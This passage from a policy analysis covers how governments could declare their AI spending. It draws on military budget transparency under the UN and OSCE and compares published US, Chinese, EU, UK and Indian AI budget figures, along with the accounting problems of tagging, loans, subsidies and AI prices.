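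For past spending, the exchange uses the categories of the UN form, so one set of figures can serve both systems. But it goes further than UNMilEx because governments also explain what they intend to do. Any state may ask another to clarify its submission, so a rival can compare this year's plan with next year's spending and ask about the difference. In 1990 the OSCE also introduced a yearly meeting to assess how states were carrying out the document as a whole.

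The power to ask questions is modest, since a government can answer evasively, but it is more than the UN has. Officials who meet every year and whose job is to read one another's tables would probably soon challenge an entry like Kuwait's.

The document also provides for inspections, but these are of limited use for checking budgets. An inspector can count the tanks in an area and compare the number with the declaration, but cannot tell by looking at a tank what it cost or which ministry paid for it.

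The exchange seems to make reporting to the UN more likely. Of the 56 OSCE states that are UN members, 38 (about two-thirds) were on the July 2025 list, compared with about one in six of the other 137 UN members. Most OSCE states are European, so other habits they share could explain part of this difference. The 18 missing states include Canada, Norway, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. These governments have agreed to give other OSCE members figures in the same categories, so the effort of compiling these figures can hardly explain why they had not reported to the UN.

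The Vienna Document has weakened. In 2019 Germany and 33 other states proposed a package of updates, which Russia rejected. Russia suspended its participation in January 2022, citing the pandemic. The German Federal Foreign Office dates Russia's permanent withdrawal from implementation to March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Armenia and Azerbaijan implement the document only in part. The remaining states continue to implement it, and some add bilateral measures.

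Most of the states still taking part are allies or on good terms, so the exchange now works best between states with the least to fear from each other. Even so, *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) recommends similar measures for military AI.

### Whether openness reduces mistrust

All of these arrangements assume that a government will worry less, and perhaps spend less, if it can see a rival's spending. The official assessments do not test this. Neither measured what anyone believed about a neighbour before and after seeing the figures. The 2010 study by UNODA and SIPRI judged the UN system's effectiveness by how many states replied and by how accurate, complete and comparable their figures were. For Argentina and Chile, CEPAL took both governments' continued use of the method as proof of its practical and political value. This is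 weak evidence, because governments continue many practices that do little good.

There is some evidence that governments use such figures. Chile's white paper says that, in economic terms, the threat a country perceives is measured by other states' published defence spending, adjusted for exchange rates and for prices such as military pay. It also describes the cycle of overestimated threats and rising budgets that UNMilEx is supposed to interrupt.

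But if governments respond to published figures, some figures will alarm them. The comparison of 1996 to 1998 showed that Chile was devoting more than twice as large a share of its economy to defence as Argentina. This would not have reassured an Argentine who had assumed the shares were similar. Openness should calm governments that had overestimated another country's spending and worry those that had underestimated it. Which effect is larger depends on how cautious governments are to begin with, and the UN record has no data on that.

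The historical cases are mixed at best. The League of Nations published military budgets throughout the rearmament of the 1930s. Russia was reporting to the UN every year when it fought Georgia in 2008, and both countries were participating states of the OSCE. Relations between Argentina and Chile did improve, but they had started to do so well before anyone compared the two countries' budgets.

That last point is the basis of the main objection to the whole idea, that openness follows good relations rather than causing them. CEPAL comes close to conceding this in its 2005 report, which says that the study resulted from political decisions by governments that already valued confidence-building. The attempt by Peru and Chile also fits the objection. They could use the same method and had a declaration by both presidents, but they trusted each other less, and the process produced little. Russia's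 withdrawal from the Vienna Document is also easier to explain as a result of bad relations than as a cause of them.

The objection is probably right about how these arrangements start, but they can still be useful once they exist. Two governments that have recently made peace still have generals and journalists who expect the worst, and a shared set of figures makes it harder for either side to exaggerate. The record of Argentina and Chile is consistent with this, but they are only one pair of countries, and nobody can know how they would have got on without the study.

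A better test would compare pairs of rivals that began reporting with similar pairs that did not, and follow their military spending for some years before and after. UNMilEx is poorly suited to this test because states choose whether to report, and many of those that do are European countries at peace with their neighbours. Any effect of the UN report is also likely to be small, because most governments already publish their military budgets at home. A declaration of AI spending could have a larger effect, for better or worse, if it revealed figures that were not public before.

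Even if openness does not cause good relations, regular reporting has a benefit. When nearly every state in a group reports each year, the others can learn something when one stops, even if that government did not intend a signal. Russia suspended its part in the Vienna Document about a month before it invaded Ukraine. The pandemic was a possible explanation at the time, and a missed exchange does not prove that an attack is coming, but the suspension gave other states one more reason to look closely. States learn almost nothing from a missing UNMilEx report, because missing reports are the norm.

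## What governments already publish about their AI spending

A government declaring its AI spending would start from its own budget, as officials do when they fill in the UN's military form. Several governments already publish figures on AI, but these cover very different things, and few record actual spending.

| Country | Figure | Year | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.9 billion dollars | Fiscal year 2024 | Federal AI research and development | Budgeted |
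| United States | 2.8 billion dollars | Fiscal year 2026 | Federal AI research and development | Requested |
| United States | 46.0 billion dollars | Fiscal year 2027 | Computing infrastructure for military AI | Requested |
| China | 2.0 to 8.4 billion dollars | 2018 | Public AI research and development | Outside estimate |
| China | 60 billion yuan | 2025 | Capital of a national AI investment fund | Announced |
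| European Union | 1 billion euros a year | 2021–2027 | AI in two EU funding programmes | Announced |
| United Kingdom | 2 billion pounds | 2025 spending review | The government's AI action plan, over several years | Budgeted |
| India | 10,372 crore rupees | Five years from 2024 | The IndiaAI Mission | Announced |
| India | 19 crore rupees | 2024–25 | The IndiaAI Mission | Spent |

(A crore is ten million.) Only the last row is an official figure for money that a government actually paid out.

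### The American total for AI research

The United States has the most developed system for counting spending on AI research. Since the budget request for fiscal year 2020, federal agencies have reported their AI spending through NITRD, a programme that coordinates government research on computing. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the latest total, the request for fiscal year 2026, at just over 2.8 billion dollars. That is about 1.6 per cent of the request for all federal research and development, including facilities, which the Congressional Research Service calculated at 181.4 billion dollars.

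The method is tagging, which means that each agency labels its own spending. The agencies sort their computing research into 12 categories, one of which is AI, and put each project in the category that fits its main purpose. Work on machine learning or machine vision is "core" AI, for example, while work on robots goes under robotics. The agencies then estimate how much of the money in the other 11 categories also supports AI. The federal total is the core plus this "cross-cutting" amount. In millions of dollars, the request for 2026 looks like this:

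| Agency | Core AI | Cross-cutting AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 171.9 | 576.3 | 748.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 412.0 | 104.7 | 516.7 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear weapons agency | 313.3 | 135.3 | 448.6 |
| Pentagon, without DARPA | 340.3 | 54.0 | 394.3 |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | 241.8 | – | 241.8 |
| All others | 354.7 | 118.5 | 473.2 |
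| Total | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

NIH, which funds medical research, ranks first only because of the cross-cutting column. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* shows the same pattern in the 2025 request, which included $309 million for core AI at NIH and $808 million for cross-cutting AI.

NIH also seems to have used a formula for its cross-cutting figures, probably working out AI's share of each category once and applying it to each year's budget. It counted 40.3 per cent of its research on large-scale data and 24.3 per cent of its supercomputing money as AI in 2024, in 2025 and in the request for 2026. The shares for the other nine categories were also constant, apart from rounding. The real mix of projects could hardly have stayed so steady while the agency's proposed computing budget fell by 41 per cent. Using fixed shares is a reasonable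 shortcut, but it means that about a fifth of the federal total would not show a shift towards AI within NIH's programmes.

Tagging can overstate AI spending when an agency labels a whole programme as AI. The Department of Education's research institute counted all of its computing research as AI in each of the three years, and ARPA-H, a health research agency, did the same in the 2026 request. AI is a priority of the current administration, so agencies have some reason to apply the label broadly.

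It can also under-count, especially for computing. The Department of Energy requested 744.7 million dollars for supercomputing infrastructure and applications in 2026 and counted only 75.4 million of that as AI. Other research shares these machines, so neither a tenth nor the whole amount is obviously wrong. For fiscal year 2027, Government Executive (2026) reports a request of 1.2 billion dollars for AI across the department, including support for AI supercomputers. The tagged total for 2026, including the nuclear weapons agency, was 531 million. The difference probably reflects both new money and a broader definition of AI spending, but the two totals don't show how much comes from each.

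The federal total also covers only research, so it leaves out spending such as the cost of buying AI services for government offices. The National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, both take part in NITRD, but its budget tables have no line for either. A rival government would presumably be more interested in their spending than in that of the Department of Agriculture, which the tables do list.

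### A fall of a third, or of 15 per cent

The American figures show money approved or requested, not money spent. The 2024 figures are labelled "actual" in the supplement, but according to a footnote they are final budget authority, which is permission to spend. The 2025 figures are estimates based on what Congress approved, and the 2026 figures are what the president requested in May 2025. The supplement came out a year after that request, when more than half of fiscal year 2026 had passed.

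Comparing these different kinds of figure can mislead. The total for AI research falls by a third, from 4.2 billion dollars in 2025 to 2.8 billion in 2026. But the 2026 figure is a request, and the National Science and Technology Council notes that agencies tend to invest more than they requested in high-priority areas. NITRD reported at the time that the request for 2025 was only 3.3 billion, so the request fell by about 15 per cent. A rival who wanted to know whether the United States was slowing down should compare the requests, although they came from two different presidents.

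NITRD also revises older figures. Its earlier table gave 3.0 billion dollars for 2024, while the new supplement gives 3.9 billion. Extra funds account for a little of the increase, and the rest could be additional projects or new decisions about what to tag. NITRD also describes its earlier series as "nondefense", although the list of contributors includes five Pentagon offices. Without a note on each revision, readers could not tell whether spending had grown or existing projects had been relabelled.

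### AI in the Pentagon's budget

The Pentagon's request for fiscal year 2027 contains much larger sums. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the defence department, has a section on new technology and autonomy worth 102.5 billion dollars:

| Budget line | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Drones and defence against drones | 53.6 |
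| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 |
| AI "pace setting projects" | 0.5 |

The three lines with AI in their names total 48.9 billion dollars, about 77 times what the Pentagon and DARPA together tagged as AI research in the request for 2026. The larger figure mostly covers building computing centres and the smaller one covers research, so the two are consistent. A government could truthfully declare either one as its military AI spending, depending on how it defined the term.

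The infrastructure line would pay for government-owned computing, some centres that contractors own and run, regional centres in the United States and abroad, and portable units for field use. The Department of War says it now buys clusters of AI chips piecemeal, which it considers inefficient. For AI-enabled deterrence, it gives a total and one sentence of description, and says the details are classified.

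Other reports on the same budget give different amounts. MeriTalk reports 58.5 billion dollars for AI and joint command and control, a total that includes the 46 billion. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* describes a 29.5 billion dollar plan for supercomputers and secure data centres, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found only 4.2 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure in the procurement tables. The last figure is smaller because those tables cover purchases of equipment, and most of the 46 billion must be in other accounts. The 29.5 billion may well be another part of the 46 billion. Adding these figures together would probably count the same money two or three times.

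An account's name is also a poor guide to its contents. The research and development accounts in this request include 24.3 billion dollars for expanding the supply of critical minerals. If the United States copied such an account into the research row of a UN form, spending on mining would make its research spending appear to surge.

Spending on autonomy is harder to count than spending on AI infrastructure, partly because a drone that a soldier steers by hand may contain no AI worth declaring. Besides the 53.6 billion dollars for drones, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including a refuelling aircraft. Only 4.5 billion of the drone money is for "collaborative autonomy". The rest is for logistics, training and personnel, defences against enemy drones, and buying the drones themselves.

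Congress has not approved most of this. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon sought "mandatory" money, outside the normal yearly budget. The $46 billion depended on a $350 billion package that Republicans would have had to pass through reconciliation, which avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported on 12 November that it was unclear whether enough Republicans supported the package. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, had already judged that it was probably no longer an option after the midterm elections.

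A week later the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that the bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senators had meanwhile moved nearly 69 billion dollars of the package into the regular defence bill, with priority for missile defence, drones and munitions. It is unclear how much of that is for AI. A foreign analyst who relied on the April request would have expected a 46 billion dollar programme that had no funding seven months later.

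### Whether the Pentagon can find its own AI spending

Auditors have doubted that the Pentagon knows what it spends on AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the department had begun an inventory of its AI activities but had left out classified ones and had no overall plan for completing the inventory. GAO recommended a roadmap for producing both the inventory and the related budget data.

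GAO has since closed that recommendation as implemented because the Pentagon gave the White House budget office a roadmap with dates for producing the count, but GAO's update mentions no completed total. In 2023 the department also issued a common vocabulary for AI, which is necessary for any count of AI spending. In August 2026 officials were still revising the directive that assigns responsibilities for AI, and expected to finish by April 2027.

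The Pentagon's accounts as a whole have the same weakness. The department failed its ninth audit in November 2026, as Newsroom America reported, and hopes for a clean audit in 2028. GAO counts this weakness among three major obstacles to auditing the entire federal government. A failed audit means that no auditor can vouch for the AI figures, though the figures may still be correct.

In a 2026 GAO review of how the government buys AI, civilian agencies also reported difficulty understanding what it costs them, according to ExecutiveGov. The cost can be hard to separate because a software supplier that adds an AI assistant to an office package may charge one price for everything.

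### China and the keyword method

China does not publish a total for its AI spending. The central government planned to spend about 398 billion yuan on science and technology in 2025, but its budget does not show how much of that was for AI. Local governments provide roughly two-thirds of public science spending, and their budgets use the same broad headings. A city that announces an AI subsidy scheme does not have to report later how much it paid out.

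State investment funds add to the uncertainty. In early 2025, state-backed investors committed 60 billion yuan to a new national AI fund. The fund will spend the money over several years by buying stakes in companies, so the full amount can't be counted as one year's spending.

Outside researchers have therefore had to estimate this spending. In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), put China's public spending on AI research and development in 2018 at 2.0 to 8.4 billion dollars. They started from the budgets of public research programmes and estimated the share that went to AI. The military part was especially uncertain, at 0.3 to 2.7 billion. Even this wide range was useful, because some commentators had been claiming that China spent tens of billions a year on AI research.

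In 2025 analysts at Bank of America expected the Chinese government to account for about 400 billion yuan, or 56 billion dollars, of that year's capital spending on AI, nearly seven times the top of the CSET range. Chinese public spending on AI had surely grown in the seven years between the estimates, but the two figures don't show how fast, because the bank counted data centres and equipment while CSET counted research.

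When a government does not tag its AI spending, researchers can search its budgets, grants or contracts for words such as "machine learning". CSET did this for the Chinese military in 2021. It went through some 66,000 purchasing records from 2020, found 343 contracts related to AI, and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than 1.6 billion dollars a year on AI. The records presumably left out the most secret purchases, so the true figure could be much higher.

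Keyword searches of the Pentagon's mandatory request can miss AI spending and also include money for other things. A search for "artificial intelligence" in the names of the budget lines finds the 48.9 billion dollars but misses all of the drone money, including the 4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy. Searching the descriptions as well adds a 1.0 billion investment fund, because AI hardware appears in a long list of possible purchases, along with minerals, factories and energy storage. Most of that money may not be spent on AI.

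Keyword search results also depend on how projects are described. A supplier can get an ordinary surveillance camera counted by using a fashionable word like "intelligent", and a secretive ministry can keep a large programme out of the results by giving it a name that doesn't suggest AI. Tagging relies on officials who know what a project does but may want to present it in a certain way, whereas a keyword search applies the same rule to everyone without taking account of what any project does. Keyword searches are probably best used to check tagged figures, since other governments could at least ask about any large gap between the two.

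### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has a target for AI investment rather than a tagged total like that of the United States. The European Commission pledged to invest 1 billion euros a year in AI from 2021 to 2027 through its Horizon Europe research programme and its Digital Europe programme. But most public money in Europe is in national budgets, and member states do not tag their AI spending in a common way. In 2024, the EU's auditors criticised the bloc's AI investment targets as vague and out of date.

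The Commission's research service estimated AI investment in the EU in 2020 at between 12.7 and 16 billion euros, but this includes spending by companies as well as governments, and covers costs such as staff training and data. The largest European figure comes from the Commission's announcement in February 2025 of InvestAI, which is supposed to "mobilise" 200 billion euros, most of it from private investors. The EU budget provides 1 billion a year for AI, and a rival should not count the 200 billion as public spending.

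The United Kingdom has no regular total for AI spending either. In its 2025 spending review, the government set aside 2 billion pounds for its AI action plan, to be spent by various bodies over several years. Governments can also withdraw spending plans after announcing them. In August 2024, a new government shelved 1.3 billion pounds of computing projects that its predecessor had announced, including 800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025, with up to 750 million pounds. During the ten months in between, planned spending on the supercomputer was zero, although the original announcement was still online.

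### The OECD's rules for research spending

A declaration could borrow from the *Frascati Manual*, the international standard for counting research published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The manual defines research and development as creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or devises new uses for it. To count as research and development, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and reproducible or transferable to others.

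Under these tests, developing a new method for training models counts as research, but paying for a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions does not, however advanced the model is. A computing centre counts to the extent that researchers use it for research, so only part of the Pentagon's 46 billion dollars would qualify. A government could run one of the largest AI systems in the world for its intelligence service and report very little research spending on it once the system worked.

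The OECD also collects data on government budget allocations for research and development. It asks the bodies that fund research how much they have budgeted, and sorts the answers into 14 objectives such as health, energy and defence. AI is not one of them, because it is a tool that serves all of them. The manual's separate list of scientific fields includes computer and information sciences, but that field is much broader than AI, and a project that uses AI to study proteins would probably come under biology.

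The OECD's statistics therefore do not isolate AI. The OECD has tried searching the descriptions of research grants for AI terms, which helps with grants but would miss a data centre bought by the defence ministry. It does, however, have a definition that many governments already apply every year. Marking the AI part of figures they already compile would be much less work than starting again, though the result would cover only research.

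### What India announced and what it spent

India publishes its AI spending as a separate budget line and reports the outcome afterwards. In March 2024 the cabinet approved 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 1.25 billion dollars at the time) for the IndiaAI Mission over five years. The mission pays for computing, datasets, training, start-ups and the development of Indian models.

The sums for its first full year, 2024–25, shrank at every stage. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* gives the original budget and the revised estimate, and Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) gives the final outlay:

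| Figure for 2024–25 | Crore rupees |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the five-year announcement | 2,074 |
| Original budget | 552 |
| Revised estimate | 173 |
| Actual spending | 19 |

The government spent 3.5 per cent of the year's budget, which was less than a hundredth of an even share of the announced total. All four numbers are official or can be calculated directly from official ones. A government could declare the first to look ambitious or the last to look harmless.

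The next year's budget was 2,000 crore rupees, which the government later revised to 800 crore. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, charts the 800 crore as actual expenditure but notes that it is the revised estimate. Treating the estimate as spending is optimistic, given what happened in 2024–25. The website veda.ng, citing a government reply to parliament, reports that the body running the mission had received only 401 crore in total by 9 February 2026, seven weeks before the end of the second year. It may have spent less than that.

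The 2026–27 budget is 1,000 crore rupees. If the government spends all of that and the 800 crore, it will have used about 18 per cent of the announced sum after three of the five years. It would then have to spend around 4,300 crore in each of the last two years to keep its original promise. Officials described the smaller budget as part of a deliberate strategy, according to TelecomLive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay*.

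New programmes often start slowly. Menon reports that the same ministry's semiconductor scheme spent 9 per cent of its budget in 2024–25, because companies receive the money only after meeting targets. Despite its low spending, the AI mission counted more than 38,000 AI chips as available to its users by December 2025. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government subsidises access.

But the number of chips can be as misleading as the announced sum. According to veda.ng, the *Economic Times* saw a letter from the mission to its suppliers that listed 33,099 chips as committed, 12,638 as assigned to users, and 7,418 as in use. A government that declared chips instead of money would need to specify which of these it was counting.

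India's line is also incomplete. Outlook Business reports that in 2025 the finance minister announced a 500 crore rupee AI centre for education, after three earlier centres for farming, health and cities. Other ministries would have to fund their AI spending from their own budgets.

### Whether any figure isolates frontier AI

None of these governments publishes a figure for frontier AI alone. The American research total combines work on large models with crop monitoring and medical imaging, and the Chinese estimates are even broader. The Pentagon's 46 billion dollar infrastructure line is the closest in scale to frontier AI spending. It would support what the department calls a "strategic training core", but it would also buy portable computers for troops, and the overview gives no separate amount for the training core.

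NIST, the US federal standards agency, plans to raise spending at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. This figure is clear and useful, but it covers the evaluation of other developers' models, so a rival could not use it to determine whether the government was building a frontier model itself.

India set aside 1,971 crore rupees for a centre to develop large Indian models, or 19 per cent of its AI mission's announced total, according to a Mint report on Magzter. None of these governments has published anything closer to a budget line for building large models. However, India reports yearly spending only for the mission as a whole. The Takshashila Institution judges that the most capable reasoning models still come from American and Chinese laboratories, while India focuses on spreading AI use.

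More precise figures exist for single projects. veda.ng cites press reports that Sarvam, an Indian company the government chose to build a 120-billion-parameter model, had a computing bill of 247 crore rupees for 4,096 advanced chips over six months. The government's subsidy covered 99 crore of this. An outsider can check the bill against the mission's published tender, in which the lowest price for a chip of this kind was 134 rupees an hour on a monthly contract. At that price, running 4,096 chips continuously for six months would cost about 241 crore, within 3 per cent of the reported bill.

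## What a comparable AI spending figure would have to count

Outsiders could check the computing bill for Sarvam's model because it covered one kind of cost at a published price. A frontier AI programme has many kinds of cost, and a government can support such a programme for years without paying any of its bills. Two governments would have to agree on what to count before they could compare their figures.

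### An AI programme on the UN form

Suppose a defence ministry ran a frontier AI programme and reported its spending on the detailed UNMilEx form. The form was not designed for this, so the placement of each cost below is inferred from the row titles and from Wezeman and colleagues' descriptions of the main headings.

| Cost | Likely rows on the UN form |
|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | Electronics and communications |
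| Data centre buildings | Electronics facilities |
| Electricity | Materials for current use, or purchased services |
| Repairs | Maintenance and repair |
| Rented computing and access to companies' models | Purchased services |
| Engineers and other staff | Active military personnel, or civilian personnel |
| Experiments and model training | Basic and applied research, or development, testing and evaluation |

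AI costs could fall in nine of the form's 28 rows, and each row would mix them with unrelated spending. In the July 2025 UN General Assembly document, for example, Australia reported 6.2 billion Australian dollars of purchased services. A contract worth 100 million dollars for access to a company's AI models would be 1.6 per cent of that row. Spending on chips would be even harder to find, because Australia entered all 14.1 billion dollars of its procurement under "other" and left the electronics row blank.

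A large purchase would be easier to notice in a small military budget. Albania reported spending 735 million leks (about 8 million US dollars) on electronics and communications, so buying a 100 million dollar computing cluster would make that figure more than ten times larger. But its neighbours could not tell from the form whether Albania had bought AI chips or radar.

Some costs also fit more than one category. One ministry might enter a researcher's salary under personnel and another under research. A ministry that switched from buying chips to renting the same amount of computing power from a cloud company would appear to be cutting investment and spending more on operations.

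The easiest fix would be to add a line under the table giving total AI spending across all the rows, though it would still cover only the armed forces.

### Where the programme begins and ends

An AI declaration would have to include spending by civilian ministries, because a model that a science ministry trains to write software can also be used to look for weaknesses in another country's networks. If the form had separate civil and military totals, governments could call most of their work civil, and their rivals would dispute the split. It is probably better to count all government AI spending together and leave the military share as an optional remark.

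For a shared computing centre, the form should show both the centre's total cost and the share that went to AI. If a university centre costs 200 million dollars a year and AI projects use 30 per cent of its chip-hours, the AI share is 60 million. Chip-hours are a convenient measure because operators usually log them anyway. The 60 million alone would understate what a rival has to worry about, since the government could turn the whole centre over to one AI project within days.

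Governments will not itemize their classified AI projects, but they can include the cost in their totals without describing the projects. This works less well if classified spending is much larger than unclassified spending. A government with a 50 million dollar unclassified programme could hardly declare 550 million without attracting attention. It might prefer to state that its total excludes classified work, so that readers at least know the figure is a minimum.

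### Support that hardly appears as spending

Governments can also help an AI company without buying anything from it. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade and industrial policy, finds that state loans and guarantees peaked during the pandemic, when governments used them as emergency measures, but have since become permanent tools.

If a government pays a billion dollars for newly issued shares in an AI company, and the shares are worth that much, the government is no poorer, but the company has a billion dollars more to spend on chips. The form should record the price and the state's percentage stake in the company. It should record later share sales separately, because subtracting the proceeds from that year's spending could make a growing programme appear to shrink. If the state controls the company outright, it should report all of the company's AI spending.

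Tax relief involves no outlay. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and gets a tenth of it back as a tax credit, the government loses $100 million in revenue. The OECD's *Quantifying industrial strategies*, which covers 20 countries, puts tax relief for industrial policy at 0.81 per cent of GDP in 2023 and grants at 0.74 per cent. A form limited to outlays would miss more than half of this support. It would also distort comparisons between countries, since Canada, Türkiye and the United Kingdom rely more on tax relief, while Czechia, Estonia and Latvia rely mostly on grants.

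Lost revenue is an estimate, though, that depends on what the company would otherwise have paid. A country with low taxes for every business gives AI companies no special relief, even if they pay less there than anywhere else.

Land and power sold below market price raise a similar problem. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If a state utility charges it 30 dollars per megawatt-hour less than the market price, the subsidy is worth about 26 million dollars a year. Outsiders can check that figure where electricity trades on an open market, but not where the state sets every price.

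### Loans and the grant equivalent

The grant equivalent of a cheap loan is the amount of money the lender is in effect giving away. According to the OECD, John Pincus of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed the method for calculating it in 1963. Rich countries have used this method to report development aid since 2019, following a decision made in 2014.

The calculation, which Cassimon, Verbeke and Renard set out for aid loans, has three steps:

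- **Present value of a repayment** = repayment ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the payment is due
- **Grant equivalent** = loan − present value of all repayments, including interest
- **Grant element** = grant equivalent ÷ loan

As the World Bank's *Grant Element Calculations* explains, a loan has a positive grant element whenever its interest rate is below the discount rate. Take an invented loan of 100 million dollars to an AI company, at 2 per cent interest, with the whole principal due after ten years:

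| Discount rate | Present value of repayments | Grant equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.8 million | 23.2 million |
| 7% | 64.9 million | 35.1 million |
| 10% | 50.8 million | 49.2 million |

The choice of discount rate can more than double the result, so governments would have to agree on a rate or state which one they used. For aid, Cassimon and colleagues favour a rate that reflects what the lender gives up. For AI, the rate a private lender would have charged may be better, because a rival wants to know how much the company gained. But that rate may not exist for a young AI company, since private banks might not have lent to it at all.

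The alternative is to add a loan when the government pays it out and subtract the repayments as they come in. The UK government's *Grant Equivalent Technical Note* describes how aid statistics used to do this. The loan above would add 100 million to the first year's figure and take 100 million off the tenth year's, and on an AI form that subtraction would look like a collapse in spending.

### Three states with the same cluster

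In a hypothetical example, three governments each obtain the use of a computing cluster with 10,000 AI chips, which costs 400 million dollars and lasts five years.

State A buys a computing cluster. State B leases an identical one for 100 million a year. State C guarantees a private loan of 400 million to a company, which buys an identical cluster, gives the government priority access and sells the spare computing time to other customers. The guarantee lowers the company's interest rate from 9 to 5 per cent, and the principal is due after five years.

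| Millions of dollars, except chips | A buys | B leases | C guarantees a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlay in year one | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Outlay in each of years two to five | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Outlay over five years | 400 | 500 | 0 |
| Cost or grant equivalent in year-one money | 400 | 433 | 62 |
| Face value of the guarantee | – | – | 400 |
| Chips the government can use | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

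If the three states reported only their outlays, as UNMilEx recommends, A would seem to have a programme four times the size of B's in the first year and no programme in the second. C would report nothing, even though its government might suddenly have to pay up to 400 million if C's company defaulted, perhaps for chips that were by then nearly worthless.

The fourth row, which discounts B's year-end payments at 5 per cent, makes A and B comparable. If A recorded depreciation instead, it would report 80 million a year against B's 100 million.

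C's 62 million is the value to the company of saving 16 million a year in interest, discounted at 9 per cent. This is a sensible estimate of the gift, but it is less than a sixth of what the cluster cost. Grant equivalents worked well for aid, where the aim is to measure how generous a donor has been. A rival government would want to know how much computing C can use, and the face value of the guarantee is a better guide to that.

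The OECD uses face values in its data on industrial policy because more countries have them. It warns that they are not directly comparable with grants and tax relief, and keeps them in a separate total, which was 0.92 per cent of GDP in 2023. An AI form should also keep them separate, because adding C's 400 million to its outlays would count money that was only promised as money spent.

### Public and private money

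Even a perfect account of government support would miss most AI spending in the United States. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million dollars in all of 2023. The amount spent in that quarter was about three and a half times the president's request for all federal AI research in fiscal year 2026.

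The two figures cover different things, since much of Anthropic's money presumably pays for serving customers and the federal figure leaves out the AI services the government buys. But if Washington declared only its 2.8 billion dollar research request, that would be less than 7 per cent of the combined total for the government and Anthropic at its current yearly rate. The share would be much smaller if the total included OpenAI, Google and the other large developers.

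How much it matters that an official total leaves out company spending depends on what a rival government fears. Anthropic's accounts would be of little use to a government worried about a secret state crash programme, but a low official total could badly mislead one worried about American AI in general, since the US government can buy access to the models that companies build. It would help if governments listed their companies' published spending separately. They should not add it to their own, because when a ministry pays a company 100 million dollars and the company spends 60 million of that on chips, adding the two totals counts the 60 million twice.

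State money is harder to identify in China. The best evidence comes from the OECD's MAGIC database, which contains estimates of the government support received by 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups, instead of relying on what governments disclosed. These estimates can include below-market loans from state-owned banks and support from cities and provinces. The OECD (2026) put total support for the 525 groups at 108 billion dollars in 2024. It found that manufacturers based in China received relatively more than their competitors, mainly as grants and below-market loans.

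The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group that quotes the OECD's report, adds that provincial lenders issue most corporate loans in China, while American, Japanese and South Korean companies benefit mainly from tax breaks. A form that counted only outlays would therefore miss much of the support in all four countries.

MAGIC is only indirect evidence about AI, since it covers chipmakers but not the developers of AI models. A subsidy to a chipmaker may still reach a developer through lower chip prices, which would reduce the developer's reported spending and make the programme look smaller.

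China's commerce ministry criticized the OECD's definition of subsidies as lacking a unified standard and said the OECD's report overlooked Chinese companies' real advantages in scale and efficiency, according to the South China Morning Post. Beijing would probably object just as strongly to an AI form that counted ordinary bank loans as state support. A form limited to loans that a government made, ordered or guaranteed would be easier to agree on, but would leave out some of the cheap credit recorded in MAGIC.

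### What the money buys

A rival would still have to work out what a given sum buys, which changes very quickly for AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

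Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the prices of AI services in three other ways and got very different answers:

| Price | Change in a year | What the same budget buys a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price of the same model (Zhu) | −10% | 1.1 times as much |
| Posted price, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | −52% | 2.1 times as much |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | No fall | No more than before |
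| Cost of a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | −92% | 13 times as much |

The price per task stopped falling because newer models generate more text to solve each problem, which offset the lower price of text. Zhu's quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that models may have seen in training hardly changed the models' ranking, but it shifted the estimated yearly price change by about two-thirds of the measured fall.

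A government that cut its AI budget in half might be able to buy half as much a year later, or more than six times as much, depending on the price measure. No price index for AI is good enough to convert declared budgets into real terms, so governments should report in current prices.

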